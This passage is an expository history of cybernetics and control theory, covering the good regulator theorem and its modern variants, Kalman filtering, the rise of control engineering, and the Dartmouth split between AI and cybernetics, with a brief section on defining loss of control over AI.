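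A military coup ended the project in September 1973, so there is little evidence about how well it would have regulated an economy. The project might have tested Beer's choice of measures, but not the law, since no experiment can overturn a theorem about tables. A ratio of actual to possible output leaves out nearly everything else about a factory, and a manager cannot use the law to work out which differences are safe to ignore.

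### Variety and loss of control over AI

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use the law in an argument about artificial intelligence in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that people who warn of losing control seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. To have control, people must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, have requisite variety, and rely only on subsystems whose goals fit their own.

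On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if a system disrupts enough of what they depend on. Chin and colleagues think this can happen with AI far below superintelligence, and that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time.

Their idea of variety is much wider than Ashby's, and includes physical force, speed of reaction and reach. This makes up for some of what the law omits, especially delay, but the theorem no longer applies, because these are not numbers of distinguishable states. Requisite variety, as they use it, is a sensible item on a checklist.

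Ashby's condition also matters when software can misbehave in a million ways and its operator's only response is to switch it off. If the switch always works, that one response is enough, because every kind of misbehaviour leads to the same outcome, as with the tortoise's shell. The operator needs more responses to stop only the harmful actions while keeping the software running and useful.

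## Must a good regulator contain a model of its world?

The law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve, whatever is inside it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ashby claimed to prove that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. Designers, they wrote, had always treated making a model as optional. They extended the claim to the brain, since a brain regulates its owner's survival. If it does this well, they argued, it must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

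The paper still has readers. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on it, sees today's research on complex systems as a revival of Wiener's cybernetics. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, use the theorem to argue for world models in AI. They take good regulation to require a one-to-one mapping between regulator and system, but the 1970 proof establishes much less.

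### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the proof, the system's state S varies at random, the regulator takes an action R, and a fixed rule Z = ψ(R, S) determines the outcome Z. At an airport, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, and R might be the instructions from the control tower. A regulator is defined by p(R|S), the probability that it takes each action in each state.

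Conant and Ashby considered three measures of a regulator's success: keeping the outcome within a set of good ones, keeping the average size of the errors small, and keeping the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), small. They chose entropy because it also works when outcomes have names but no numbers, such as the species of fish in a trawl. By this measure, an optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

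Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), so it always responds to the same state with the same action. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator contains no needless randomness.

The proof relies on the concavity of entropy. Suppose that an optimal regulator, when the system is in state s, sometimes does r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let q be the share of these occasions on which it does r₁. Raising q moves probability from z₂ to z₁. The graph of H(Z) against q is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end, where q is 0 or 1. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are the only outcomes, the entropy is 0.97 bits when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, 0.88 bits when they are 0.7 and 0.3, and zero when they are 1 and 0.

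A regulator that mixes r₁ and r₂ therefore cannot be optimal. In a given state, an optimal regulator can randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one of them and drop the others without changing Z. Doing this for every state leaves a regulator with exactly one action per state, which is the function h.

### A regulator that keeps only parity

Let S be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, let R be any of the same four values, and let Z = (S + R) mod 2, so Z is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. All three regulators in the table always produce Z = 0, so the entropy of Z is zero, the lowest possible.

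| State S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = S mod 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R = S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| R = S mod 2, plus 2 at random | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 or 3 |

The regulator R = S mod 2 keeps only whether S is odd or even, so it takes the same action in state 0 as in state 2. The regulator R = S copies the state completely. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because both are functions of S. It excludes only the random regulator, which Conant and Ashby would call "unnecessarily complex", although it produces exactly the same outcomes as the other two.

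Of the 256 functions from the four states to the four actions, 32 hold Z constant, and only eight of those 32 give every state its own action. Good regulation therefore does not need the one-to-one mapping that Alicea and colleagues describe.

If we change the rule to Z = S × R, a regulator that always plays 0 is optimal, because the outcome is always 0. Its action is a constant function of S, so we can learn nothing about the system from it, yet by the standard of the 1970 paper this regulator is a model of the system.

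### The objections

Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and moved by small steps to a map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, a subway map that shows only the connections, and a flow of electrons that simulates underground water in Arizona. They found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make any claim true, including the one in their title.

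They settled on defining a regulator as a model of the system when its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h". In their abstract they make the stronger claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that the two match part for part. But the mapping in the theorem can merge states, as the parity regulator does, or even merge them all into one.

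The mathematician John Baez got stuck trying to reconstruct Conant and Ashby's proof. He complained that the paper used non-standard notation and never clearly stated its hypotheses or conclusions, and he ended up writing out his own guess at its central idea. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only to good regulators that are not needlessly complex, although Conant and Ashby's title refers to every good regulator.

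John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2021 that the result was close to trivial because the function can be constant. Richens, Abel and colleagues agree in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. This is the most damaging objection because it challenges the conclusion even if the mathematics is correct.

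The minimum-entropy criterion can also rank a regulator that does nothing as the best. Suppose a pond always turns to green slime if nobody tends it, and tending it works only half the time. Leaving the pond alone gives the lowest entropy because the outcome is certain.

The thermostat is the most familiar counterexample. A commenter on Harwood's post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argued that a thermostat regulates a room at whatever temperature somebody sets, without modelling anything, whereas in the theorem the regulator never receives the outcome, the outcome never affects the system, and no time passes. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and was never meant to improve thermostats. He suggested imagining that the game repeats at every step, with no memory of earlier rounds.

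Conant and Ashby called regulation by error primitive. They gave the example of a cow, whose brain raises heat production if its blood cools. If icy air blows on the cow, however, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its blood warms without cooling first. A regulator that waits for an error cannot reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, because the error has to occur before it can respond. They thought the theorem covered such regulators too, as long as some information about the disturbance reached them through the system. But the theorem describes only the best possible regulator. A thermostat that lets the room drift by a degree each way can be good enough for the people in the room without meeting the theorem's conditions.

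Later researchers have tried to prove something closer to the title, and each has had to define "model". The word has no settled meaning in AI either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together.

### The internal model principle

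The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the most precise of these results, the internal model principle, in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) describes it, the principle applies to linear systems whose laws do not change with time, with disturbances that come from a source of the same type. Francis and Wonham proved that if a controller brings the error to exactly zero in the long run, and still does so when the system differs somewhat from its description, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

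For example, suppose a steady wind pushes a ship 8 degrees off course. If u is the correction, the error is y = u + 8. One controller sets each new correction to −0.5 times the last error:

u(t + 1) = −0.5 y(t)

The errors run 8, 4, 6, 5, 5.5 and settle at about 5.3, so the ship never gets back on course. Another controller adds the same amount to its previous correction:

u(t + 1) = u(t) − 0.5 y(t)

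Now the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1 and keep shrinking toward zero. When the error is zero, this controller repeats its last correction, u(t + 1) = u(t). A steady wind follows the same law, because it does not change from one moment to the next, and this shared law is the internal model. If the rudder is only 80 per cent as effective as expected, the error still goes to zero, whereas a fixed correction of −8 would leave an error of 1.6 degrees.

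The controller's internal model represents the wind but not the waves, and the controller needs no copy of the ship. To cancel a regular roll, the controller would need a component that can oscillate at the same frequency. A thermostat that switches its heater on and off never holds the error at exactly zero, so the principle does not require it to contain a model.

The principle is narrower than the claim in the 1970 title, but it is definite enough for engineers to test. Ruffini notes that versions for nonlinear systems need further conditions, and that nobody has a complete nonlinear equivalent without them.

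### Memory and a choice of games

Wentworth kept the structure of the 1970 argument and changed its assumptions. His regulator receives an observation X, which may reveal only part of the system's state S, and it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. In Harwood's summary of the first result, if two observations give the same probabilities for S, written P(S|X), the best regulator without needless randomness takes the same action after both. It therefore behaves as if it had worked out P(S|X) and ignored everything else about X.

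This still allows a constant function, so Wentworth added a bottleneck. The regulator receives X early and can keep only a memory M of it. Later it receives an input Y, which determines the game, and it must act on M and Y alone. He assumed that M is good enough for the best play in every game, that it holds nothing unnecessary, and that the games are varied enough for any difference in P(S|X) to change the best action in at least one of them. Under these assumptions, M holds exactly the information in P(S|X), so "model" here means a memory from which one could recover the probabilities of the system's states given X.

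The parity example shows why the variety of games matters. If the only game is Z = (S + R) mod 2, and the regulator wins when Z = 0, then it only needs one bit of memory, the parity of S. If Y can also select the game Z = (S + R) mod 4, the regulator needs a different action for each state, so it has to remember both bits of S. If it remembered only the parity, it would win the new game half the time.

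Neural networks roughly fit this pattern, with training data as X, the weights as M and each new task as Y. But real training data may not be varied enough to make every feature of the world matter, and then the theorem guarantees less.

Wentworth was unsure whether his first result would hold for entropy. When maximising utility, a regulator can choose the best action for each observation separately. When minimising entropy, the best action for one observation depends on the actions chosen for the others. In the parity game, if the regulator always plays 0, each state leads to a single outcome, but odd and even states lead to different outcomes, so the total entropy is one bit.

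Harwood proved that the result does hold, allowing both the system's state and the outcome to include some randomness that the regulator cannot see. If a regulator randomises between two actions after the same observation, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions each action would give. Because entropy is concave, always choosing one of the two actions gives entropy at least as low as randomising, and strictly lower if the two distributions differ. The same argument applies to two observations that imply the same distribution over the system's state, P(S|X), such as one weather forecast in English and another in French. A regulator that responds to them differently either produces outcomes with higher entropy than necessary or is needlessly complex.

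Harwood notes that his theorem concerns the relation between a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. A good regulator behaves as if it calculates P(S|X), but it could be a lookup table, and in some settings it could still be a constant.

### The thermostat's beliefs

Virgo and colleagues found a way to include the thermostat. They describe an agent and its environment as deterministic machines with internal states that change in discrete steps. The agent's present state determines its action, and what it senses determines its next state, but it need not observe the whole environment. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, and the agent is a good regulator if the pair can start in this set and never leave it.

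Suppose that a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at readings of 20 or below and off at 21 or above, and the good set runs from 19 to 25 degrees. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20, a minute later the room is at 20 or 21. If the heater is off and the room is at 21 or 22, it is again at 20 or 21 a minute later. So the pair never leaves these combinations:

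- heater on, room at 19 or 20
- heater off, room at 21 or 22

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. These beliefs change correctly. If someone who believes the room is at 19 or 20 turns on the heater and then gets a reading of 21, they should conclude that it is at 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which represents the less exact belief that it is at 21 or 22. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way, as long as its beliefs never exclude the truth.

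Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always place the environment within the good set. Unlike the 1970 theorem, this covers every good regulator. A "model" here is a description of the environment that an observer attributes to the agent, and another observer could attribute a different one.

The theorem is this general because the beliefs are the list of safe combinations read in another way, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. Anything that stays safe therefore has them. Their example is a doorstop, which has one state and one unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions it should be in. They call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They do not yet have a measure that separates trivial models from ones like the detective's,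 and without one the theorem cannot show that a particular regulator has a model worth looking for.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs, W and R, that exchange signals and produce a record of outcomes. He measures a record's complexity, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly do not. The record has complexity a with the regulator switched on and b with it switched off. Ruffini calls the regulator good if the gap Δ = b − a is greater than zero.

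In this framework R contains a model of W if knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter. The number of bits saved is M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R). Ruffini assumes in advance that shorter programs are more probable and proves that, given a record x,

P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. For example, suppose a record takes 1,000 bits without the regulator and 100 with it, so that Δ is 900. If the two programs share only 890 bits, the bound is C/1,024, and each further missing bit halves it.

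The theorem applies to any computable system and to a single record, without assumptions about linearity or the statistics of the disturbance. But nobody can compute K exactly, so it has to be estimated with compression programs. The theorem also shows only that a good regulator probably shares information with the system it regulates, not that it must. Suppose a regulator's only action is to press the off switch of a complicated machine. The record becomes all zeros, so the gap is large, but the regulator is too short a program to share many bits with the machine. The theorem allows this case but gives the pair a very low probability, largely because complicated machines are improbable to begin with. That is little help when the machine is already known to be complicated.

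### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came closest to what Conant and Ashby wanted to prove. They assume an environment with a finite number of states. The probability of moving to each next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. A "world model" is an estimate of the transition probabilities within a stated error.

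Here an agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is its depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot on an icy floor moves forward on 70 per cent of its attempts and slips on the rest. We give it a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then moving forward on at most k of 20 attempts, or by pressing a green button and then moving forward on more than k. If k is 13, the chance of moving forward more than 13 times is 61 per cent, so a perfect agent presses green. If k is 14, the chance of moving forward at most 14 times is 58 per cent, so it presses red.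 The switch at 14 out of 20 gives an estimate of 70 per cent. We can do this without looking inside the robot or knowing how anybody trained it.

For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.07. At a depth of 1,000 it is about 0.02. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 100 is about 0.0047, larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

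Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents whose goals concern only the next step. They constructed an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Together the two theorems suggest why the 1970 argument fell short. The regulator in that argument has one fixed task, and someone can design a good response to a single task without putting a model of the world in the regulator. An agent that has to do well on many long tasks can't do so without such a model.

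They tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and shrank with goal depth about as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, though 20 states are very few.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues say this, and they draw no deeper conclusions about what an agent knows. The robot's 70 per cent could come from an explicit calculation or from a long list of habits.

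Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. His agents can choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or question, and its choices would reveal nothing. He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. We can ask the robot to choose between three successes in a row and one slip. Three successes have a probability of 0.34 and a slip 0.30, so it should choose the successes. If we ask for four successes instead, their probability is only 0.24, so it should choose the slip. From those two answers, we can infer that its chance of moving forward is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

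His other extension, which he calls somewhat counterintuitive, covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Even if every state looks the same to it, a near-optimal agent still encodes the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states. The agent can do no better than choose which button to press and then wander at random, since the theorem puts no limit on time. It may reach its goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without encoding the underlying world at all. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities one could recover in that case.

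## What did control engineering keep, and what did it leave out?

Control engineering took feedback as its central subject, as cybernetics did, and became a lasting discipline. It could do so without cybernetics because its own tradition was older. When control theorists proved the internal model principle in 1976, their field had textbooks, professorships and an international federation.

### Feedback before Wiener

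Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces feedback devices back to Greek water clocks, but much of the mathematics came from the telephone business. Long lines needed many amplifiers, and each added distortion. In August 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, realised on a ferry crossing the Hudson that negative feedback would reduce the distortion but also lower the amplification. His 1934 paper contained essentially the same algebra that Wiener later applied to a motor under load.

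Feedback could also make an amplifier oscillate, so Black took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist, who in 1932 published a test for stability that does not require an equation for the circuit. An engineer opens the loop, sends in a steady tone at each frequency, and measures the strength of the returning tone and how far it has fallen out of step. Each measurement becomes a point on a diagram. The point's distance from the centre shows the tone's strength, and its angle shows how far the tone is out of step. In the ordinary case, the closed loop is stable if the resulting curve does not go round the point where a tone returns at full strength and exactly reinforces itself.

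The hand with the late reading, from the discussion of purpose tremor, is a simple example. A swing that repeats every six steps comes back to reinforce itself at k times its original strength, so the swings stop dying away at k = 1, as before. At k = 0.5, the correction could double before reaching that limit. Engineers call this factor of 2 the gain margin, a term from Bode, whose straight-line rule had matched Wiener's predictor.

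Other engineers worked on machines that moved things, and in 1934 Hazen summarised what they knew in a paper on the theory of servomechanisms. Mindell credits him with shifting attention from how a machine settles to how it behaves while conditions are changing. Hazen seems to have known Nyquist's work, but like almost everyone else he did not see how closely a servomechanism resembled a feedback amplifier.

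Oil and chemical plants had their own control tradition, and by the end of the 1930s they could buy controllers that combined three corrections, based on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Nicholas Minorsky had recommended the same combination for steering ships in 1922. According to Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID controller*, there was no established method for choosing the three settings, so the Taylor Instrument Companies investigated the problem, and J. G. Ziegler published the results in two papers.

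Even the ambition to extend ideas about control beyond engineering had a precedent. Hermann Schmidt, who chaired a German engineers' committee on control, gave a talk in October 1940 on how control engineering related to economics, the social sciences and culture, before Wiener's group had published anything on the subject.

### The wartime laboratories

The war brought these traditions together. The American fire-control division funded eighty projects, of which Wiener had two. At MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, Albert Hall applied Nyquist's test to servomechanisms in his 1943 doctoral thesis. He had to choose an amplification that made a servo fast without making it exaggerate its commands. If G is the measured response of the open loop, the closed loop multiplies a command by G/(1 + G). Hall found that the points where this ratio has the same size lie on a circle. He could lay a transparent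 sheet of such circles over the measured curve and read off the amplification he wanted. MIT's Radiation Laboratory turned the idea into a more convenient chart. In Britain, a "Servo-Panel" met about monthly from 1942 to 1945 to share such results.

Black and Nyquist had developed feedback theory within communication engineering by 1934, and Hall and his colleagues applied it to servomechanisms. This history contradicts Wiener's later claim to credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering". Mindell observes that Wiener rarely cited work on feedback done between Maxwell's paper and the end of the war, which helps explain why his readers thought the theory was new.

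### What the engineers took from Wiener

Engineers adopted Wiener's statistical design method, which fitted a servo to the statistics of the command and the noise instead of the pure tones used in Hall's method.

Engineers were slow to accept Wiener's approach. In a 1946 report, Blackman, Bode and Shannon summarised it at length and then rejected it for fire control. They objected to judging gunnery by squared error and to his assumptions about how pilots behave. They still treated the true flight path as a signal and tracking errors as noise, and separated the two with a filter that passed only slow changes. Bissell nevertheless calls Wiener's general approach seminal for later work.

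Its main limitation was that it assumed the statistics stayed constant. A missile burns fuel, grows lighter and climbs into thinner air within minutes, so its behaviour at launch is a poor guide to its behaviour later.

### Kalman's filter

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, described the signal by its state. A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict what it will do. For a plane in straight flight, position and velocity will do. In general, engineers write

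x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

where x is the state, u the input and y the output, with random terms added for disturbances and noise.

The signal used earlier to illustrate Wiener's predictor has a very simple state, a single number:

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t)

Here w is a random disturbance with variance 0.19, which keeps the variance of x at 1. Each reading adds noise with variance 0.25. The filter stores only its current prediction and P, the expected squared error of that prediction. When a reading arrives, it does three things:

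1. It calculates K = P/(P + 0.25), the weight the reading deserves.
2. It moves its estimate from the prediction towards the reading by K times the difference.
3. It multiplies the estimate by 0.9 to get the next prediction, whose expected squared error is 0.81(1 − K)P + 0.19.

| Reading | P before the reading | K | P for the next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.80 | 0.352 |
| Second | 0.352 | 0.58 | 0.308 |
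| Third | 0.308 | 0.55 | 0.302 |
| After many | 0.301 | 0.55 | 0.301 |

The last column matches the errors of Wiener's method for one reading, two readings and an infinite past. If the first two readings are 2 and 1, Kalman's filter predicts 1.44 after the first reading and 1.06 after the second, and Wiener's two weights also give 1.06. When the statistics are constant, the two methods solve the same problem but place different demands on the engineer and the equipment.

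Each past reading added to Wiener's weighted sum must be stored and needs its own weight and equation. Kalman's filter never returns to an old reading. If the state has six numbers, the filter stores six estimates and a six-by-six table of expected errors, however long the flight lasts. This mattered most for digital computers, since Wiener's electrical circuits held the past as charges and currents rather than as separate readings.

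Suppose next that one sensor reading has a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.25. Wiener's fixed weights, which settle at K = 0.55, would give an estimate with an expected squared error of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.30 from ignoring the reading. Kalman's filter lowers K to 0.23 for that reading, which brings the expected squared error down to 0.23. But the filter takes the variances as given, so someone has to supply the new value when the sensor becomes less reliable.

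To use Wiener's method, an engineer had to measure correlations and then solve an integral equation. Kalman's filter takes a few lines of arithmetic per reading, but it requires a model of how the signal arises, here the numbers 0.9 and 0.19. Physics supplies a good model for a missile. Nobody had one for a bomber pilot trying not to be hit, so Kalman's filter would not have solved the problem with Wiener's predictor.

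Kalman and Bucy (1961) modestly described the novelty as a combination of two well-known ideas, the description by states and a geometrical view of least squares. An important by-product was duality, a link between estimating a system and steering it. Suppose a ship's heading error shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step without help, and the rudder can correct it further. If the penalty is 0.19 for each squared unit of error and 0.25 for each squared unit of correction, the best correction is 0.49 times the error. This calculation uses the same equation as the one for P, and 0.49 is 0.9 times the settled value of K. Wiener had argued that control and communication belong together. Duality gave engineers an exact form of that claim for linear systems, which they could use without reading *Cybernetics*.

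Both filter papers appeared in a mechanical engineers' journal. According to the mathematics writer Cipra, they helped people reach the moon in the late 1960s and later helped airline pilots find their destinations.

### Textbooks, posts and customers

By 1948, students could learn control from several books. *The First Dozen Control Books in English*, a list on an MIT website, has nine entries dated between 1943 and 1948, including books by Hall, Bode and three members of the Radiation Laboratory. These books taught methods that a newcomer could practise on worked problems.

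Control engineering gained its own committees, conferences and international federation. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers set up a subcommittee on servomechanisms in 1946, and the Institute of Radio Engineers formed a committee on feedback control in 1952. International conferences were held at Cranfield in England in 1951 and at Heidelberg in 1956. The International Federation of Automatic Control was founded in 1957 and held its first congress in Moscow in 1960, where Kalman presented his work on duality.

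John Westcott's career shows how control engineers trained their successors. He belonged to the Ratio Club, a British dining club for people interested in cybernetics, and was the first person in Britain to lecture on the subject. But his 1951 doctoral thesis was on servomechanisms, and from 1966 he headed a new department of computing and control at Imperial College London. There he supervised doctoral students in control, some of whom trained others, which is the kind of self-renewal that Turner's definition of a discipline requires.

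Industry had paid for feedback research from the start. Åström, in *Automatic Control Emerges*, lists Siemens, Sperry, Honeywell, General Electric and AT&T among the firms that dominated the early work. After the war, Bell's fire-control group designed the Nike anti-aircraft missiles, and control engineers found new customers in refineries and chemical plants. In 1959, Texaco used a computer to control processes at its Port Arthur refinery. These customers could state a goal, such as using less fuel or shortening a flight, and check whether it had been met.

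Control engineering was not especially unified. Early post-war authors complained about one another's jargon, and Mindell describes how the field diverged into process control, inertial guidance, systems engineering and military command systems. These divisions did less harm than similar ones did in cybernetics, because the specialists already had jobs in engineering departments and firms.

### What the engineers dropped

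Wartime engineers had studied people closely, but only as parts of a machine. George Philbrick, who worked in the fire-control division, wrote that people "track" during every conscious moment, and he included the nervous system in his model of tracking. The division described a human operator by speed of response and accuracy, and treated fatigue and emotional stability as outside variables to exclude. This made sense for designing a gunsight, but it left out how a person decides what to track, or gives up and does something else.

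Several engineers kept their wider interests. Arnold Tustin, who had worked on control systems for British guns, wrote a book applying control ideas to economics, while the German engineers Winfried Oppelt and Karl Küpfmüller studied biological systems. In 1949 Gordon Brown and Donald Campbell of MIT told a meeting of mechanical engineers that automatic control was relevant to air and water pollution near factories. These were individual efforts, and a student could qualify in control without studying biology or economics.

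Control engineering almost completely dropped the question of where goals come from. In the ship example, the goal enters as two weights, 0.19 on error and 0.25 on using the rudder. If the owner decides that rudder movements matter only a tenth as much, the best correction rises from 0.49 to 0.80 of the error. The theory gives the best correction for any pair of weights, but it does not determine which pair is right. In digital adaptive control, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, a controller could re-estimate the system and revise its own rules, much as Ashby's homeostat changed its settings, but the designer still chose the standard of success.

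Nahas objected that a navy gave the torpedo its purpose. This is not a problem for control engineers, who build systems to serve a customer's purpose. But for anyone who wanted cybernetics to explain purpose in animals and people, the hardest remaining question was where purpose comes from.

### Where the name survived

Some engineers kept the word "cybernetics". The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen published *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954, while he was still in the United States, and returned to China the next year to lead its missile research. He selected the parts of Wiener's subject that help in designing controlled and guided systems. Most of the book covers servomechanisms and filtering, though it also has chapters on Ashby's ultrastability and on von Neumann's method of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. The book soon appeared in several languages, and engineers used it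 as a basic text on automation. In 1962 Qian founded China's first cybernetics laboratory with Song Jian and Guan Zhaozhi. Cybernetics fell into disrepute in China after the break with the Soviet Union, and recovered when Deng Xiaoping made modernisation a priority.

In the United States the word "cybernetics" survives in the name of the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Umpleby treats the institute as the main professional home of Wiener's branch of cybernetics, and gives its principal concern as systems engineering. He says this branch "became part of electrical engineering", which is true of the statistical methods, but the feedback theory had been in the field since Black and Nyquist.

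## Why did artificial intelligence and cognitive science separate from cybernetics?

Control engineers left the question of how minds work to other people. In the summer of 1956 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, brought together some of the people who wanted to build thinking machines and gave the subject a new name, artificial intelligence (AI).

Before the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the boundary between cybernetics and artificial intelligence was vague. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the project, wrote to a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics had been his chief interest for four or five years, and by cybernetics he meant thinking machines. Grace Solomonoff reconstructs the summer from participants' notes, including Ray's, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Some participants called the subject automata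 theory or complex information processing.

### The choice of name

McCarthy had already tried a more cautious name. He and the mathematician Marvin Minsky spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, and McCarthy and Shannon then collected papers for a volume published in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled finding many of the papers pedestrian, so he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" when naming the Dartmouth summer meeting.

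McCarthy does not mention Wiener in that recollection, but he gave a second reason in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays about the field (a draft of the review dates from 1989). He had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analogue feedback "seemed misguided," and to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The two reasons are compatible, but McCarthy wrote both down about thirty years after the event, and he called the second only "one of the reasons."

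*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) mentions neither cybernetics nor Wiener, although much of it would have suited a Macy conference. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. One of the proposal's seven topics was networks of neurons, with credit to McCulloch and Pitts. Shannon proposed to study information flowing in closed loops, where delay becomes important, and to build simple brain models matched to simple environments. Minsky wanted to train a machine by trial and error.

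McCarthy disagreed with this approach. He thought that trial and error applied directly to sensing and movement would never produce very complicated behaviour. People seemed to handle complicated matters through language, so he proposed an artificial language in which a computer could state conjectures and refer to its own progress. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which draws on unpublished archives, describes the relations between the three fields in the 1950s as complex. The proposal supports this description, since its four authors agreed on a name for the subject well before they agreed on a method.

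They also applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had backed cybernetics. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had paid for Wiener's work with Rosenblueth in the 1940s. McCarthy asked for $13,500 and got $7,500, which the official in charge called "a modest gamble."

### Who came to Dartmouth

The meeting ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August, with three to eight people present on a typical day. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. McCarthy remembered no real joint work. When he asked the group about a joint chess project, Minsky was strongly against it and most of the others were lukewarm.

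Several cyberneticians attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. Ray Solomonoff's list of twenty participants includes Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow, as well as Shannon. MacKay had planned to stay for the whole workshop but did not attend. McCarthy and Shannon had suggested von Neumann to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955, the year he became ill with cancer.

Wiener is missing from both Solomonoff's list and the list of 47 interested people that McCarthy later circulated, which includes Ashby, Bigelow, McCulloch and MacKay. Another participant, Trenchard More, placed Wiener thirtieth of 32 in a ranking that included both actual and suggested attendees. Someone may therefore have thought of inviting him, but these lists don't show whether anyone did. They also include none of the anthropologists, sociologists or psychoanalysts from the Macy conferences.

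On 23 July Ashby described his homeostat, a machine that tried random settings until it became stable. Its weaknesses came up at once. If it learned to handle one situation and then a second, it took as long as before to relearn the first, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. Ashby was fascinated by the idea that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that the only task left is to select from it. McCarthy also thought search was the only real problem, and wanted to know how to speed it up. Solomonoff noted that "Ashby feels the same but has fewer ideas."

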